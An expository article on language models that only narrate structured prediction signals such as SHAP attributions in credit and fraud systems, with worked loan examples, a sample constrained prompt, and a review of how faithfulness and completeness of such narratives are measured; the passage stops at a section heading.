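# Language models that only explain structured signals, and how their explanations are checked

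## From a model's output to a written explanation

A lender can base a credit decision on a statistical model and use a language model only to put the decision into words. The statistical model, or prediction model, estimates a risk, and the lender's software turns the estimate into a yes or a no. The language model then receives a few machine-readable outputs, called structured signals, and writes a short text about them for the applicant or the loan officer. A language model in this role is called a narrator, and its text, the narrative, should convey what the signals contain in terms an ordinary person can follow. Researchers have built such systems for credit scoring, fraud detection, hiring and education.

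### The signals

Most of these prediction models are classifiers, which assign each case to a class, called its label. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 39,239 consumer loans, labelled 1 if the lender wrote the loan off and 0 if the borrower repaid it. A classifier usually derives the label from a predicted probability, a number between 0 and 1. The paper writes this probability as p = f(x), where x is the list of the applicant's features (income, loan amount and so on) and f is the model.

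To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, such as the probability of default above which a lender refuses a loan. This is a policy choice that inspecting the model can't explain, and 0.5 is often a poor value. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) studied loans of which about 22% ended in default. They set the threshold at 0.362 because it gave the best F1 score on their training data (F1 balances the share of flagged loans that default against the share of defaults that the model flags). They concede that this criterion is economically arbitrary, and add that the choice of threshold affects a lender's costs more than the choice of model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used thresholds from 0.1, for pupils at risk of failing their final year, to 0.5, for law students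 at risk of failing the bar exam, simply to have enough unfavourable decisions to study.

Some systems also sort the probability into a band such as high, moderate or low. A risk flag is a simpler marker that a rule sets when some condition holds, for instance when a document is missing. The rule may run separately from the prediction model.

The remaining signal is the feature attribution, a signed number for each feature that measures how much that feature raised or lowered a given prediction. For example, a hypothetical loan model predicts the probability of default. Its average prediction, the base value, is 0.20, and its prediction for one applicant is 0.45.

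| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | | 0.20 |
| Loan term | 48 months | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| Account balance | 150 euros | +0.10 | 0.48 |
| Payment record | no missed payments | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Time in current job | one year | +0.03 | 0.45 |

The model's output of 0.45 is above the lender's threshold of 0.40, so the lender declines the application. A separate rule has also raised the flag "income not verified". The flag is not an input to the model, so it has no attribution and does not affect the output. The lender would have declined the application without it.

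A positive value in this table counts against the applicant, because the model predicts default. In other systems, positive values count towards granting credit, so a narrator that isn't given the convention can misstate the direction of every effect. The rows are ordered by absolute size, so the clean payment record ranks third even though its effect is favourable.

### How SHAP values add up

The attributions in the loan table are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the base value and the prediction:

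f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

The base value φ₀ is the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the applicant's features. Revealing the features one at a time changes the expected prediction at each step, and each change is attributed to the feature just revealed. But the amount attributed to a feature depends on the order in which the features are revealed.

If the model used only the term and the balance, and not the payment record or the job, its expected prediction would be 0.20 with neither known, 0.36 with only the term known, 0.28 with only the balance known, and 0.48 with both known. The term adds 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16 if it comes first and 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20 if it comes second. The average is 0.18, the figure in the table. The balance adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, for an average of 0.10. Adding the two averages to the initial 0.20 gives 0.48, the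 prediction with both known.

Four features have 24 possible orders, and SHAP averages over all of them. Since only the set of features already revealed matters, and not the order within that set, the average for feature i reduces to a sum over sets S that leave out i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here m is the number of features, and f(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions sum to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

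SHAP values can also add up to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of a probability. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) uses such values in a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move funds. An attribution of +0.5 on that scale raises a probability of 0.45 to about 0.57, but raises a probability of 0.02 only to about 0.03. A sentence like "the term added 18 percentage points", which is correct for the loan in the table, would therefore be a mistake for the money-mule model. That model also has 280 features, and the language model receives only the ten with the largest attributions, which will not generally add up to the prediction.

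### Why people want prose

The loan table is about as easy as such tables get, but most applicants would still struggle with it. Van den Bulck and colleagues doubt that a loan applicant can do anything with a SHAP value of +0.135, and Pratama and Tseng doubt that a loan officer can. Bar charts are the usual remedy, but they become unwieldy beyond about 100 features, according to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, who leads the research covered in that article, says that with natural language, designers don't have to choose which features to show. This seems too hopeful, because a paragraph has less room than a chart and somebody still has to choose which features it mentions.

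People also wanted such texts before language models could write them. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, cite analysts in finance and fraud detection who wrote narratives for SHAP charts by hand. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, the field that produces methods such as SHAP.) They also cite the EU's data-protection regulation, which requires clear and plain language. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people subject to certain high-risk decisions, including credit scoring, a right to a meaningful explanation, and Geng and colleagues cite two American statutes that require lenders to give reasons for some credit decisions. None of these laws mentions language models. Geng and colleagues warn that attributions alone do not establish that an explanation is legally sufficient. Prose written from those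 attributions is unlikely to establish it either.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes descriptions, which list features and their numbers, from narratives in a stricter sense, which connect them. A description of the declined loan might read: "The most important feature is the loan term (48 months), with a SHAP value of +0.18. The second most important is the account balance (150 euros), with +0.10." A narrative might read: "The long repayment period raised the estimated risk the most, and the low balance raised it further. A clean payment record lowered it, but not enough to bring it under the lender's limit."

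The second version reads better, and surveys of readers mostly favour such texts over raw attributions. But the table gives no basis for two of its words, "long" and "low". Forty-eight months is long only compared with other loan terms, so designers often supply a value for comparison. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave the narrator a row for each of the four most important features, with the SHAP value, the applicant's or team's own value, the average over the training data and a short description. Van den Bulck and colleagues instead used averages among accepted cases. One of their narratives describes an applicant much like the one above, taken from a set of 1970s German loan records. It gives a 70% likelihood of credit risk, names the 48-month term as the most influential factor and compares it with an average of around 18 months among approved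 applicants.

### From templates to prompted models

For a long time, explainability researchers took little interest in written explanations. *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 papers from 2006 to 2021 and found only a handful that considered or produced explanations in natural language.

The early systems filled in templates. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on the same German loan records and explained one refusal with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. Fixed sentence patterns then turned the nine attributions into three paragraphs, from the most influential feature to the least. Such a program cannot invent a feature or reverse a sign unless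 a programmer has made an error, but its text can still mislead. The text gave the total influence as "81.0% to refuse credit, versus 19.0% to give credit". The 81% is the negative attributions' share of the sum of the absolute values of all the attributions, but a reader could easily take it for the probability of default.

Templates also produce stiff prose, which is the main complaint against them. But *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, still uses templates, assembling its sentences by rule to keep them faithful to the Shapley values.

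Around 2023 researchers tried training small language models for the task. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei asked eight computer scientists to describe attribution charts in writing. They collected 700 texts and kept the 469 that proved accurate. They then fine-tuned two existing models, BART and T5, which means they trained them further on examples of this one task, each pairing a set of attributions with its description. Before the attributions reached the model, a program converted them into a line of text and replaced every feature name with a placeholder such as F4. Another program put the real names back at the end. Because the input didn't show whether F4 was an income or the acidity of a wine, the model could not use prior associations with either in its explanation.

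The results were fluent but often wrong. In the BART texts that the researchers checked by hand, 25% to 42% of sentences contained an error or made no sense, depending on the configuration. Sentences about groups, such as "all the remaining features", were the worst.

Large prompted models made the texts easier to produce and changed their content. Martens and colleagues used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, so no one had to collect training pairs. Their prompt described the dataset, explained SHAP values, supplied the table and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made its prediction. The prompt kept the feature names, so GPT-4 could draw on what it had learned about loans, football or schools. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues later instructed their narrator models to suggest briefly why each feature might have mattered. This goes beyond restating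 a table, because the suggestions come from the language model's general knowledge, and the prediction model may have nothing corresponding to them.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, kept closer to restatement and used a few handwritten examples to guide the style. Much of the later work concerns checking the explanations. For example, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) adds components that look for errors in the narrator's draft and send it back for revision.

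### Narrating, guessing and self-explanation

A language model could write "The 48-month term counted most against you" in three different situations, which the literature does not always distinguish.

In the first case, called narration, the language model has the loan table and puts it into words. In *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*, Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues (2025) describe language models in this role as "post-hoc narrative translators rather than autonomous explainers", and Geng and colleagues also describe the model as a translator. Anyone with the table can check the sentence about the term, which is right if the table has the term at the top with a plus sign.

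In the second case, the language model is given the application and the outcome but no attributions, and it guesses what drove the prediction. Martens and colleagues call these explanations LLMstories, to distinguish them from XAIstories, which rest on an attribution table or some other computed explanation. The guess may be correct, since long loans are often risky and language models have learned this from their training text. But it rests on general knowledge, and the particular prediction model may have learned something unusual. When Geng and colleagues compared such guesses with computed attributions, agreement was generally low.

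In the third situation, the language model reads the application, decides, and then gives its own reasons, without a separate prediction model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that a language model may give a coherent rationale for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one.

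The first two of these objections don't apply to narration. The prediction model finishes before the narrator starts, so nothing the narrator writes can change the 0.45, and the attributions are calculated outside the language model. The last objection still applies, but less strongly. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a narrator can also omit findings or invent causes, but for the declined loan, a reviewer can check the text against a table of four signed numbers. A reviewer who reads "your short time in the job was the main problem" can see at once that this factor comes last in the table.

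## Restricting a language model to narration

Restricting a language model to narration means making the decision final before the model runs, so that nothing it writes can change the outcome. In the declined-loan example, the lender's software records the refusal before the model receives any input. The lender would still decline the loan if the narrative were deleted or replaced with nonsense.

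This restricts the narrator's authority. Designers can also restrict the information it receives and the content it may write. A narrator with no authority may still receive the applicant's whole file and be free to comment on any of it. Removing its authority protects the decision but doesn't make the text more accurate, so most of the techniques below limit information or content.

### Authority

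Authority is the easiest of these to remove because it depends only on the order in which programs run. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses how to help a student. A small trained network scores five options, including a tutor's call, a reminder and no action, and the software picks the one with the highest score. The same inputs always lead to the same action, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. This is true of any fixed function, as the paper concedes, and such a function also repeats its mistakes when given the same inputs.

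The restriction is weaker when a person acts on the text. In the money-mule system at the Singapore bank OCBC, the score is final before the narrator starts, but analysts read the narrative before deciding whether the customer is a mule. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* acknowledges that the narratives may influence the analysts' decisions.

Nor is it enough for fixed rules to compute the outcome. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, had six language models examine 1,195 program files for signs of malware. In one arm of the study, the model wrote a list of claims about each file and gave every claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then added them up:

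score = Σ weight(category) × multiplier(severity)

For example, a claim that the program may install itself permanently has a weight of 2.0. It contributes 2.5 points at severity 4, where the multiplier is 1.25, and 3.0 points at severity 5, where the multiplier is 1.5. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, files scoring below 2.575 counted as benign. If this were the only claim, the language model's choice between severity 4 and 5 would determine whether the verdict was benign or suspicious.

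The language model therefore still determines the verdict, through a formula applied to its claims. When Choi ran a smaller set of files ten times each, all ten verdicts agreed for only 50% to 86% of the files, depending on the model and the type of file. Applying the formula again to stored claims reproduced all 9,456 recorded verdicts, but this shows only that the arithmetic is repeatable. All six models were also 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave a verdict directly than when the formula was used. However, the formula lets an analyst inspect and revise the scoring without calling the language model again. A narrator's claims never enter a score, so running it ten times would produce ten explanations of the same decision.

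### Information

The usual first step is to turn every signal into text. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which concerns energy systems, gives the language model the prediction, a ranked list of features, the direction of each feature's effect, and scores for the reliability of the attributions. The model receives no images of attribution charts, so it can't misread the length of a bar.

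Images are harder because their attributions form a heatmap over pixels and have no feature names. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to reduce each heatmap to a few statistics and a rough location from a fixed vocabulary, such as "top-left" or "center". The same heatmap always yields the same words. But the conversion discards the shape of the bright area and doesn't identify the object there. A narrator given only the information that the classifier chose "cat" and relied on the center of the picture would have to guess that the center contains the cat's face.

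A language model can also misdescribe the values in a table. OCBC's prompt includes a description of every feature, yet the model wrote in one published narrative that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)". The figure is probably the customer's age.

Most designers then keep only the features with the largest attributions. A shorter list keeps the text short and gives the language model fewer items to confuse, but it discards evidence. Pratama and Tseng gave the language model four of 17 inputs, which on average carried 72.3% of the total absolute attribution. The loss may be greater at OCBC, where the language model receives ten features and even the 15 that matter most across customers account for only about 46% of the total.

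In the loan example, a narrator given only the term and the balance would have figures that sum to 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.48 instead of 0.45, and nothing to indicate that the payment record counted in the applicant's favour. A simple fix is to add a row for everything else, here −0.03. The figures then add up, but this row combines the payment record's −0.06 with the job's +0.03, and in other cases it could hide much larger effects that cancel out.

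Withholding the raw record restricts the model further. Pratama and Tseng's prompt contained the applicant's full profile alongside the four selected features, and one narrative cited the applicant's age as a reason, though age was in the profile and not among the four. Without the profile, the model would not have had access to the age, though it could still have made one up. But a model without the record can't relate the size of a loan to the borrower's income unless both are among the selected features. Burton and colleagues went further and replaced feature names with placeholders, but a model given only "F4" in place of "income" can't explain what an income is.

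### Content

Written rules are the easiest way to limit what a language model writes. OCBC instructs its narrator to cite only the supplied features and not to speculate. Pratama and Tseng asked for two or three sentences that name at least three features and contain no numerals. Rules can cover matters that a program can't easily check, such as tone, but the model may not follow them.

Failure rates can be high. Mermigkis and colleagues gave their narrators guidelines, background on the data and a description of the attribution method, then checked the explanations by hand. Between 22% and 41% were faulty, depending on the model. These were open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably do better. At OCBC, evaluators scored three models of similar or larger size on 20 alerts. Common faults included exaggerated SHAP values, some ten times too large. The bank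 responded with stricter rules and periodic human review.

An output schema fixes the form of the answer. OCBC requires the answer in JSON, a standard machine-readable format, with a list of red flags, the reason for each and the features that support it. A program can reject an answer with a missing field or, if the schema lists the permitted names, an answer with an invented feature. But it can't check whether a well-formed statement is true. The model may also fail to complete a long schema. When Geng and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to rank 24 features, it often stopped after one or two, and it never produced a complete list in nearly 2,000 valid responses.

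Evidence identifiers tie each claim to its source. If the loan term is row A1, the model must attach "A1" to any sentence about the term, and a program can confirm that the row exists. This exposes claims with no source and saves a reviewer from searching for the right row. But the program would still accept a false sentence with a valid identifier, such as "the long term lowered your risk (A1)" when row A1 shows that it raised the risk. Someone also has to number the evidence, store it with the text, and remove the labels before the applicant reads it.

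The narrator can also write a placeholder for each number, which a program replaces with the stored value. This rules out tenfold errors in those figures. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposed a variant for statistical data at the World Bank. The language model writes the number itself, together with the identifier of a record. The display software compares the number with the value in that record and marks it as verified if they match. A number without an identifier appears without the mark. Since the software adds the mark, the model can't fake it by writing "verified".

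The rule for matching numbers is a policy choice. Rounding to one decimal place would accept 0.2 for the loan term's 0.18, which may be tolerable, but it would also accept 0.0 for the job's 0.03. Neither placeholders nor marks verify the words around a number. For example, "Your low balance added 18 percentage points" would pass if the figure carried the loan term's identifier. Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole statement. A model that often omits the identifiers also leaves much of its text unmarked, even where the numbers are right.

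### A prompt for the declined loan

A prompt that combines these techniques could look like this:

```
Explain this loan decision to the applicant in at most four sentences.

Decision: declined (final)
Probability of default: {P}     Lender's limit: {L}

A1  loan term, {T}                      raised the risk most
A2  account balance, {B}                raised the risk
A3  payment record, no missed payments  lowered the risk
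A4  all other features together         raised the risk slightly
F1  income not verified                 did not affect the decision

The paragraph should:
- mention only what is listed, and keep each direction as given
- discuss A1 to A3 in that order
- add no causes, comparisons or advice
- contain no digits, and copy the placeholders in braces

Return JSON: {"sentences": [{"text": "...", "evidence": ["A1"]}]}
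```

A suitable first sentence would be "The repayment period of {T} raised the estimated risk the most", with A1 as its evidence. A program then replaces {T} with "48 months". The program can also reject any answer that contains a digit or an unknown identifier. If it rejects an answer, the lender can send a fixed template instead.

The narrator's input doesn't include 0.45 or 0.40, so it can't misquote them. It also doesn't show how close they are, so "well above the lender's limit" would be a guess. The program would accept the first sentence even with "lowered" in place of "raised", because the identifier and the placeholder would still be valid. Catching that error requires checking the sentence's meaning.

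### Supplied and unsupplied rankings

Geng and colleagues measured the effect of giving a language model the attributions. They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), and ranked the 24 features by importance for each of 500 loans. The loans included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each outcome. They then asked three language models, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, to return a ranking as JSON.

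In the supplied condition, the prompt contained the finished ranking. Only one of the 3,000 outputs had an error in form, where Claude changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years". All the valid outputs had exactly the right features in the right order.

In the unsupplied condition, the language model saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability but no ranking. Some prompts added two worked examples, the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data. The language models were asked to name four features, and the table gives the average share of the prediction model's top four that they named.

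| Condition | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking supplied (valid outputs) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not supplied | 0.06–0.20 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Not supplied, two worked examples | 0.18–0.52 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Expected from random choice | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last row follows from the set-up, since four names drawn at random from 24 would include, on average, a sixth of the right ones. Without examples, the language models did little better than chance. For logistic regression, two of the three did clearly worse than chance, presumably because the regression relied on features other than the usual ones in lending. Examples helped, but the best average was only about half.

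The task was much too easy for the perfect scores to be evidence that language models understand attributions. The prompt presented the names in order and asked the model to copy them in the same order, which a one-line program could do. The list had no attribution values or signs, and the answer contained no prose, so the model had no opportunity to reverse a direction or invent a cause. It would presumably have copied a shuffled list just as well. Geng and colleagues similarly describe the result as ranking preservation, not as understanding or verification, and suggest shuffled rankings and decoy features as future tests.

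More narrowly, the result shows that the models followed the prompt's instruction not to reorder the features using their knowledge of credit. One of the lists put the borrower's region eighth and the interest rate seventeenth, an order that few credit analysts would guess. But the models had no borrower details that might have suggested a different order. Keeping to the ranking would be harder for a narrator that also saw the full application.

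### A controlled workflow for fraud scores

Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, combined several restrictions in a task that required written explanations. A fraud analyst wants to know why one payment has a different risk score from similar payments. A program finds up to ten of the most similar past transactions whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2. For each feature, it then subtracts the average SHAP value among these references from the target's own:

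Δφ = φ(target) − average φ(references)

A feature that raises all the scores equally can't explain the difference between them, so its contrast is zero, however large its SHAP value. The program gives each important piece of evidence an identifier, and the language model writes a diagnosis from this evidence alone. A validator, also an ordinary program, checks the format, the identifiers, the stated limitations and the labels that compare local effects with the model's general behaviour. If the diagnosis fails, the language model gets the list of errors and one more attempt.

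Dou and Cao ran the workflow three times on each of 300 simulated transactions, 100 from each of three risk bands. They also ran the same language model 900 times without the workflow, using the same question, prediction model and data. The score was final in both conditions, so only the limits on information and content differed.

All 900 controlled runs used valid references, SHAP contrasts and identifiers, and all passed the validator. Of the unguided runs, 43.2% produced a set of references, 1.8% produced a set with the required gap in scores, 52.8% used SHAP values, and none attached identifiers.

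The design of this comparison favours the workflow. The unguided model had no information about the gap of 0.2 or the identifiers, so its failure to supply them is unsurprising. The SHAP figure is more informative, because the model had the files it needed to calculate the values but often did not compute them.

One transaction shows why the choice of references matters. It scored 0.93, and the unguided model compared it with transactions that also averaged 0.93. The model named the transaction amount as the strongest factor, which may explain why the score was high but not why it differed from lower ones. The workflow chose references that averaged 0.38. The amount had raised their scores too, and the main differences were in the customer's average spending over the previous day and week.

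In a separate test, the validator accepted all 39 statements in three supported diagnoses and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Dou and Cao note that passing means a diagnosis agrees with the recorded evidence, not that its judgment about fraud is correct. They used one simulated dataset and one language model, and they didn't ask fraud analysts whether the diagnoses were useful.

### Separating evidence from wording

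A narrator given a single prompt has to select the evidence, plan the text and write it in one step. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates these tasks when explaining diabetes and stroke predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each case, a record called an ExplanationCard holds the prediction, the SHAP values, descriptions of the features and the limits on what the text may claim. No later step can alter the card, so the evidence is the same for every audience.

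Three language-model components then work from the card. The Framer plans the order, tone and necessary cautions, the Narrator writes the text, and the Reviewer compares the draft with the card and the plan. The Reviewer can send the draft back to either of the others, up to two times in total. In one stroke case, it rejected a patient's text that listed hypertension among the reasons for a positive prediction, although hypertension had a negative SHAP value. The system stores every intermediate version, so a developer can see whether an error began in the plan or the wording. Each text takes at least three model calls, and up to nine if both revisions restart from the plan.

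When another language model read the texts written for clinicians and data scientists, it recovered every feature's direction correctly and nearly all of the ranking. The patients' texts did much worse. They deliberately omitted the feature values and moved features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the order. But the reader model also recovered the right direction for only about 70% of features, compared with 99% for texts from a single prompt that simply described the audience. Some of this loss may come from vague wording rather than reversed directions, since a gentle text for patients can leave it unclear which way a feature counted. Language-model judges still ranked the full system's patient texts first among those of 14 systems.

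## Faithful, complete and plausible explanations

Musicco and colleagues' texts for patients show that a narrative can do well by one standard and badly by another, so a high score means little until the reader knows what it measures. Four standards recur in this research.

Signal faithfulness is how well a narrative's claims agree with the signals the narrator received. For the declined loan, these are the attributions, the probability, the limit, the decision and the flag. Model faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with how the prediction model actually reached its output. Completeness is how much of the signals' content, or of the content that matters, the narrative states. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is correct.

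Papers often use "faithfulness" for either of the first two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, mean faithfulness to the model's true reasoning process, whereas Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mean faithfulness to the table given to the narrator. Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind them.

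### Three versions of one refusal

A narrator might explain the declined loan like this:

> Your account balance of 150 euros and your one year in your current job raised the estimated risk. Your record of no missed payments lowered it, but not enough to bring it under our limit.

Everything here agrees with the signals, but the text omits the 48-month term, which raised the estimate the most. The applicant could reasonably conclude that the balance was the main problem, pay some money in and apply for another 48-month loan.

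Another narrator might write:

> The 48-month repayment period raised the estimated risk the most, and your account balance of 150 euros raised it further. You have missed no payments, but your short record also counted against you because it doesn't show that you could keep up payments on a loan of this length.

This explanation is persuasive because lenders do worry about short records, but it is false. The payment record counted in the applicant's favour, and an applicant without the table cannot know that.

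It is also possible to leave nothing out:

> The base value was 0.20. The loan term (48 months) added 0.18, the account balance (150 euros) added 0.10, the payment record (no missed payments) subtracted 0.06, and the time in current job (one year) added 0.03. The output was 0.45, above the threshold of 0.40, so the application was declined. The flag "income not verified" was raised but had no effect on the output.

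This is accurate and complete but nearly useless to most applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg treat readability as a separate quality, though a text that readers can't follow is unlikely to convince them.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, put completeness into numbers. Their system predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and a language model explains the predictions. One of their measures, SHAP-mass coverage, is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to features the narrative mentions:

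coverage = Σ |φᵢ| over the important features mentioned / Σ |φᵢ| over all the important features

They leave out features with an absolute attribution below 0.01. For the loan narrative that omits the term, coverage is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.03) / 0.37, or 51%. A stricter measure, which they take from Explingo, counts a feature only if the narrative gives its name, value and direction correctly.

| Loan narrative | SHAP-mass coverage | Name, value and direction all correct |
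|---|---|---|
| Omits the loan term | 51% | 3 of 4 features |
| Reverses the payment record | 92% | 2 of 4 features |
| Lists every figure | 100% | 4 of 4 features |

The false narrative scores far higher on coverage than the true but partial one, because coverage only measures whether a feature appears. The stricter measure reverses the order, but it doesn't distinguish false statements from omissions. The narrative with the reversed payment record loses one feature for stating a falsehood and another for leaving out the job. It seems better to report completeness and signal faithfulness separately, as Van den Bulck and colleagues do. The two smallest of their five narrator models mentioned 94% and 97% of the three most important features, but got only 76% and 71% of the directions right.

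The table has no column for model faithfulness because nobody can judge it from the signals. If the attributions were wrong, the narrative that lists every figure would also be wrong about the model. The persuasive narrative could even be right by accident if the attribution for the payment record had the wrong sign.

### From the table to the model

Applicants presumably care about the model that turned them down, and only indirectly about a table of SHAP values. The usual argument for checking narratives against the table has two premises:

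1. The narrative matches the attributions.
2. The attributions match the model.
3. Therefore, the narrative matches the model.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this. They write that if the SHAP table is fully faithful, a narrative that is faithful to the table is also faithful to the prediction model. He and Martens make the same assumption.

The first premise requires every claim the narrative makes about the features to match the table, including their order and the size of their effects. It can't cover statements that have no counterpart in the table, such as the remark that the payment record is "too short". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues class such remarks as assumptions and leave them out of their faithfulness scores. A narrative can therefore get every rank, sign and value right and still contain claims about the applicant or the model that the argument doesn't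 support.

The second premise holds only if the attributions describe how the model arrived at 0.45. Local accuracy, the property that makes SHAP values add up, doesn't guarantee this, because the total would still be 0.45 if a programming error swapped the figures for the term and the balance. The software must also have used the version of the model that made the decision. Even correctly calculated SHAP values have been criticized, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge.

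An explanation can also match the table and still mislead. Given the +0.18 for the loan term, a narrator can fairly report that the term raised the estimate the most. The applicant may well conclude that a 24-month loan would have been approved, but the table doesn't contain the model's prediction for a 24-month loan. So even if both premises are true, they support a narrower conclusion than the one a reader is likely to draw.

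In practice neither premise holds completely, and partial agreement doesn't carry over as full agreement does. Suppose the table gives the right direction for three of the loan's four features, and the narrative repeats three of the table's four directions correctly. If the two errors concern different features, the narrative matches the model on only two of the four. If they concern the same feature, they cancel out and the narrative matches the model on all four. Two scores of 75% can therefore give a final score of 50% or 100%. The same is true with more features, and in the worst case the two error rates add up.

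Omissions from the prompt and the narrative also compound. Pratama and Tseng's prompts included features that carried, on average, 72% of the total attribution. A narrative that covered 90% of that share would account for only 65% of the total.

Researchers can sometimes measure both steps. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) checks narratives about what an AI agent did against both a structured report and the trace, the record of the agent's steps. The comparison with the trace requires human annotators, so it covers only a subset of the narratives. A random forest's calculations can be recorded too, but people use attributions because an annotator cannot read and summarise hundreds of decision trees.

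The second premise is only partly true, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and showing yet again that a method is not perfectly faithful achieves little. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. This advice fits the second premise better than the first, which involves questions that usually have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a sentence reverses the sign of a number in a four-row table.

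### Hard cases

One of He and Martens' narratives explains why a football team was unlikely to win a Man of the Match award. It calls the lack of goals the most influential factor, says that possession "slightly" improved the odds, and describes the shots on goal as a "minor" boost. It lists the features in the right order, but "minor" doesn't mean less than "slightly", and the language model that extracted the ranking from the text got it wrong. He and Martens call such texts "arguably" faithful, but it may be more accurate to call this one incomplete, because it doesn't fully specify the ranking. A revised version that called the features the second, third and fourth factors solved the problem.

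Another narrative, about a student, presented its four features in the right order, but the sentence about the last and least important one began with "most critically". The checking model ranked that feature as the second most important. This reading seems fair, and the narrative is unfaithful despite the correct order.

In a third narrative, the father's job was the most influential factor and "slightly" boosted the student's chance of passing. An optional component of He and Martens' system, which looks for incoherent passages, recommended deleting "slightly" as a contradiction. The two expressions don't contradict each other, because "most influential" compares a feature with the other features and "slightly" describes the size of its effect. If a loan applicant's estimated risk were 0.23 against a base value of 0.20, with +0.02 from the term and +0.01 from everything else, the term would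 be the most important factor and still have a slight effect. Deleting "slightly" would make the narrative smoother but less informative. The word would be wrong for the declined loan, where the term accounts for 18 of the 25 points between the base value and the output.

In general, editing for coherence made the explanations less faithful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of revision raised the share of features in the right order from 0.905 to 0.960, but the share fell to 0.860 when the coherence component took part. According to He and Martens, the component sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, or even reversing an effect to match common sense.

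True statements can also mislead by their order. The narrative "Your one year in your current job raised the estimated risk. So did your balance of 150 euros and the 48-month term" gives the correct direction for every feature, but most readers would assume that the job mattered most. If the lender's prompt asks for features in order of importance, the wrong order makes the narrative unfaithful. Without that instruction, one could argue that the narrative doesn't rank the features at all. But applicants don't know the prompt, so it seems reasonable to judge the narrative by the ranking an ordinary reader would infer. This requires finding out what ordinary readers infer.

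A narrative can leave out the flag "income not verified" and still have a coverage of 100%, since the flag has no attribution. But the applicant may need to know about the flag before applying again, so designers have to decide which signals a complete narrative must state, and they can't do this from SHAP values alone. Mentioning the flag carelessly can also mislead the applicant. Both sentences in "We declined your application. Your income was not verified" are true, but together they wrongly suggest that the application was declined because the income was not verified.

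Adding that the flag had no effect is the safe choice, but it takes up space. In a study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote narratives about rejected law-school applicants and sometimes added, correctly, that gender and race had played no part in the decision. Under a 250-word limit, narratives with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the less important features, compared with 23.6% for narratives without it.

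### Convincing readers

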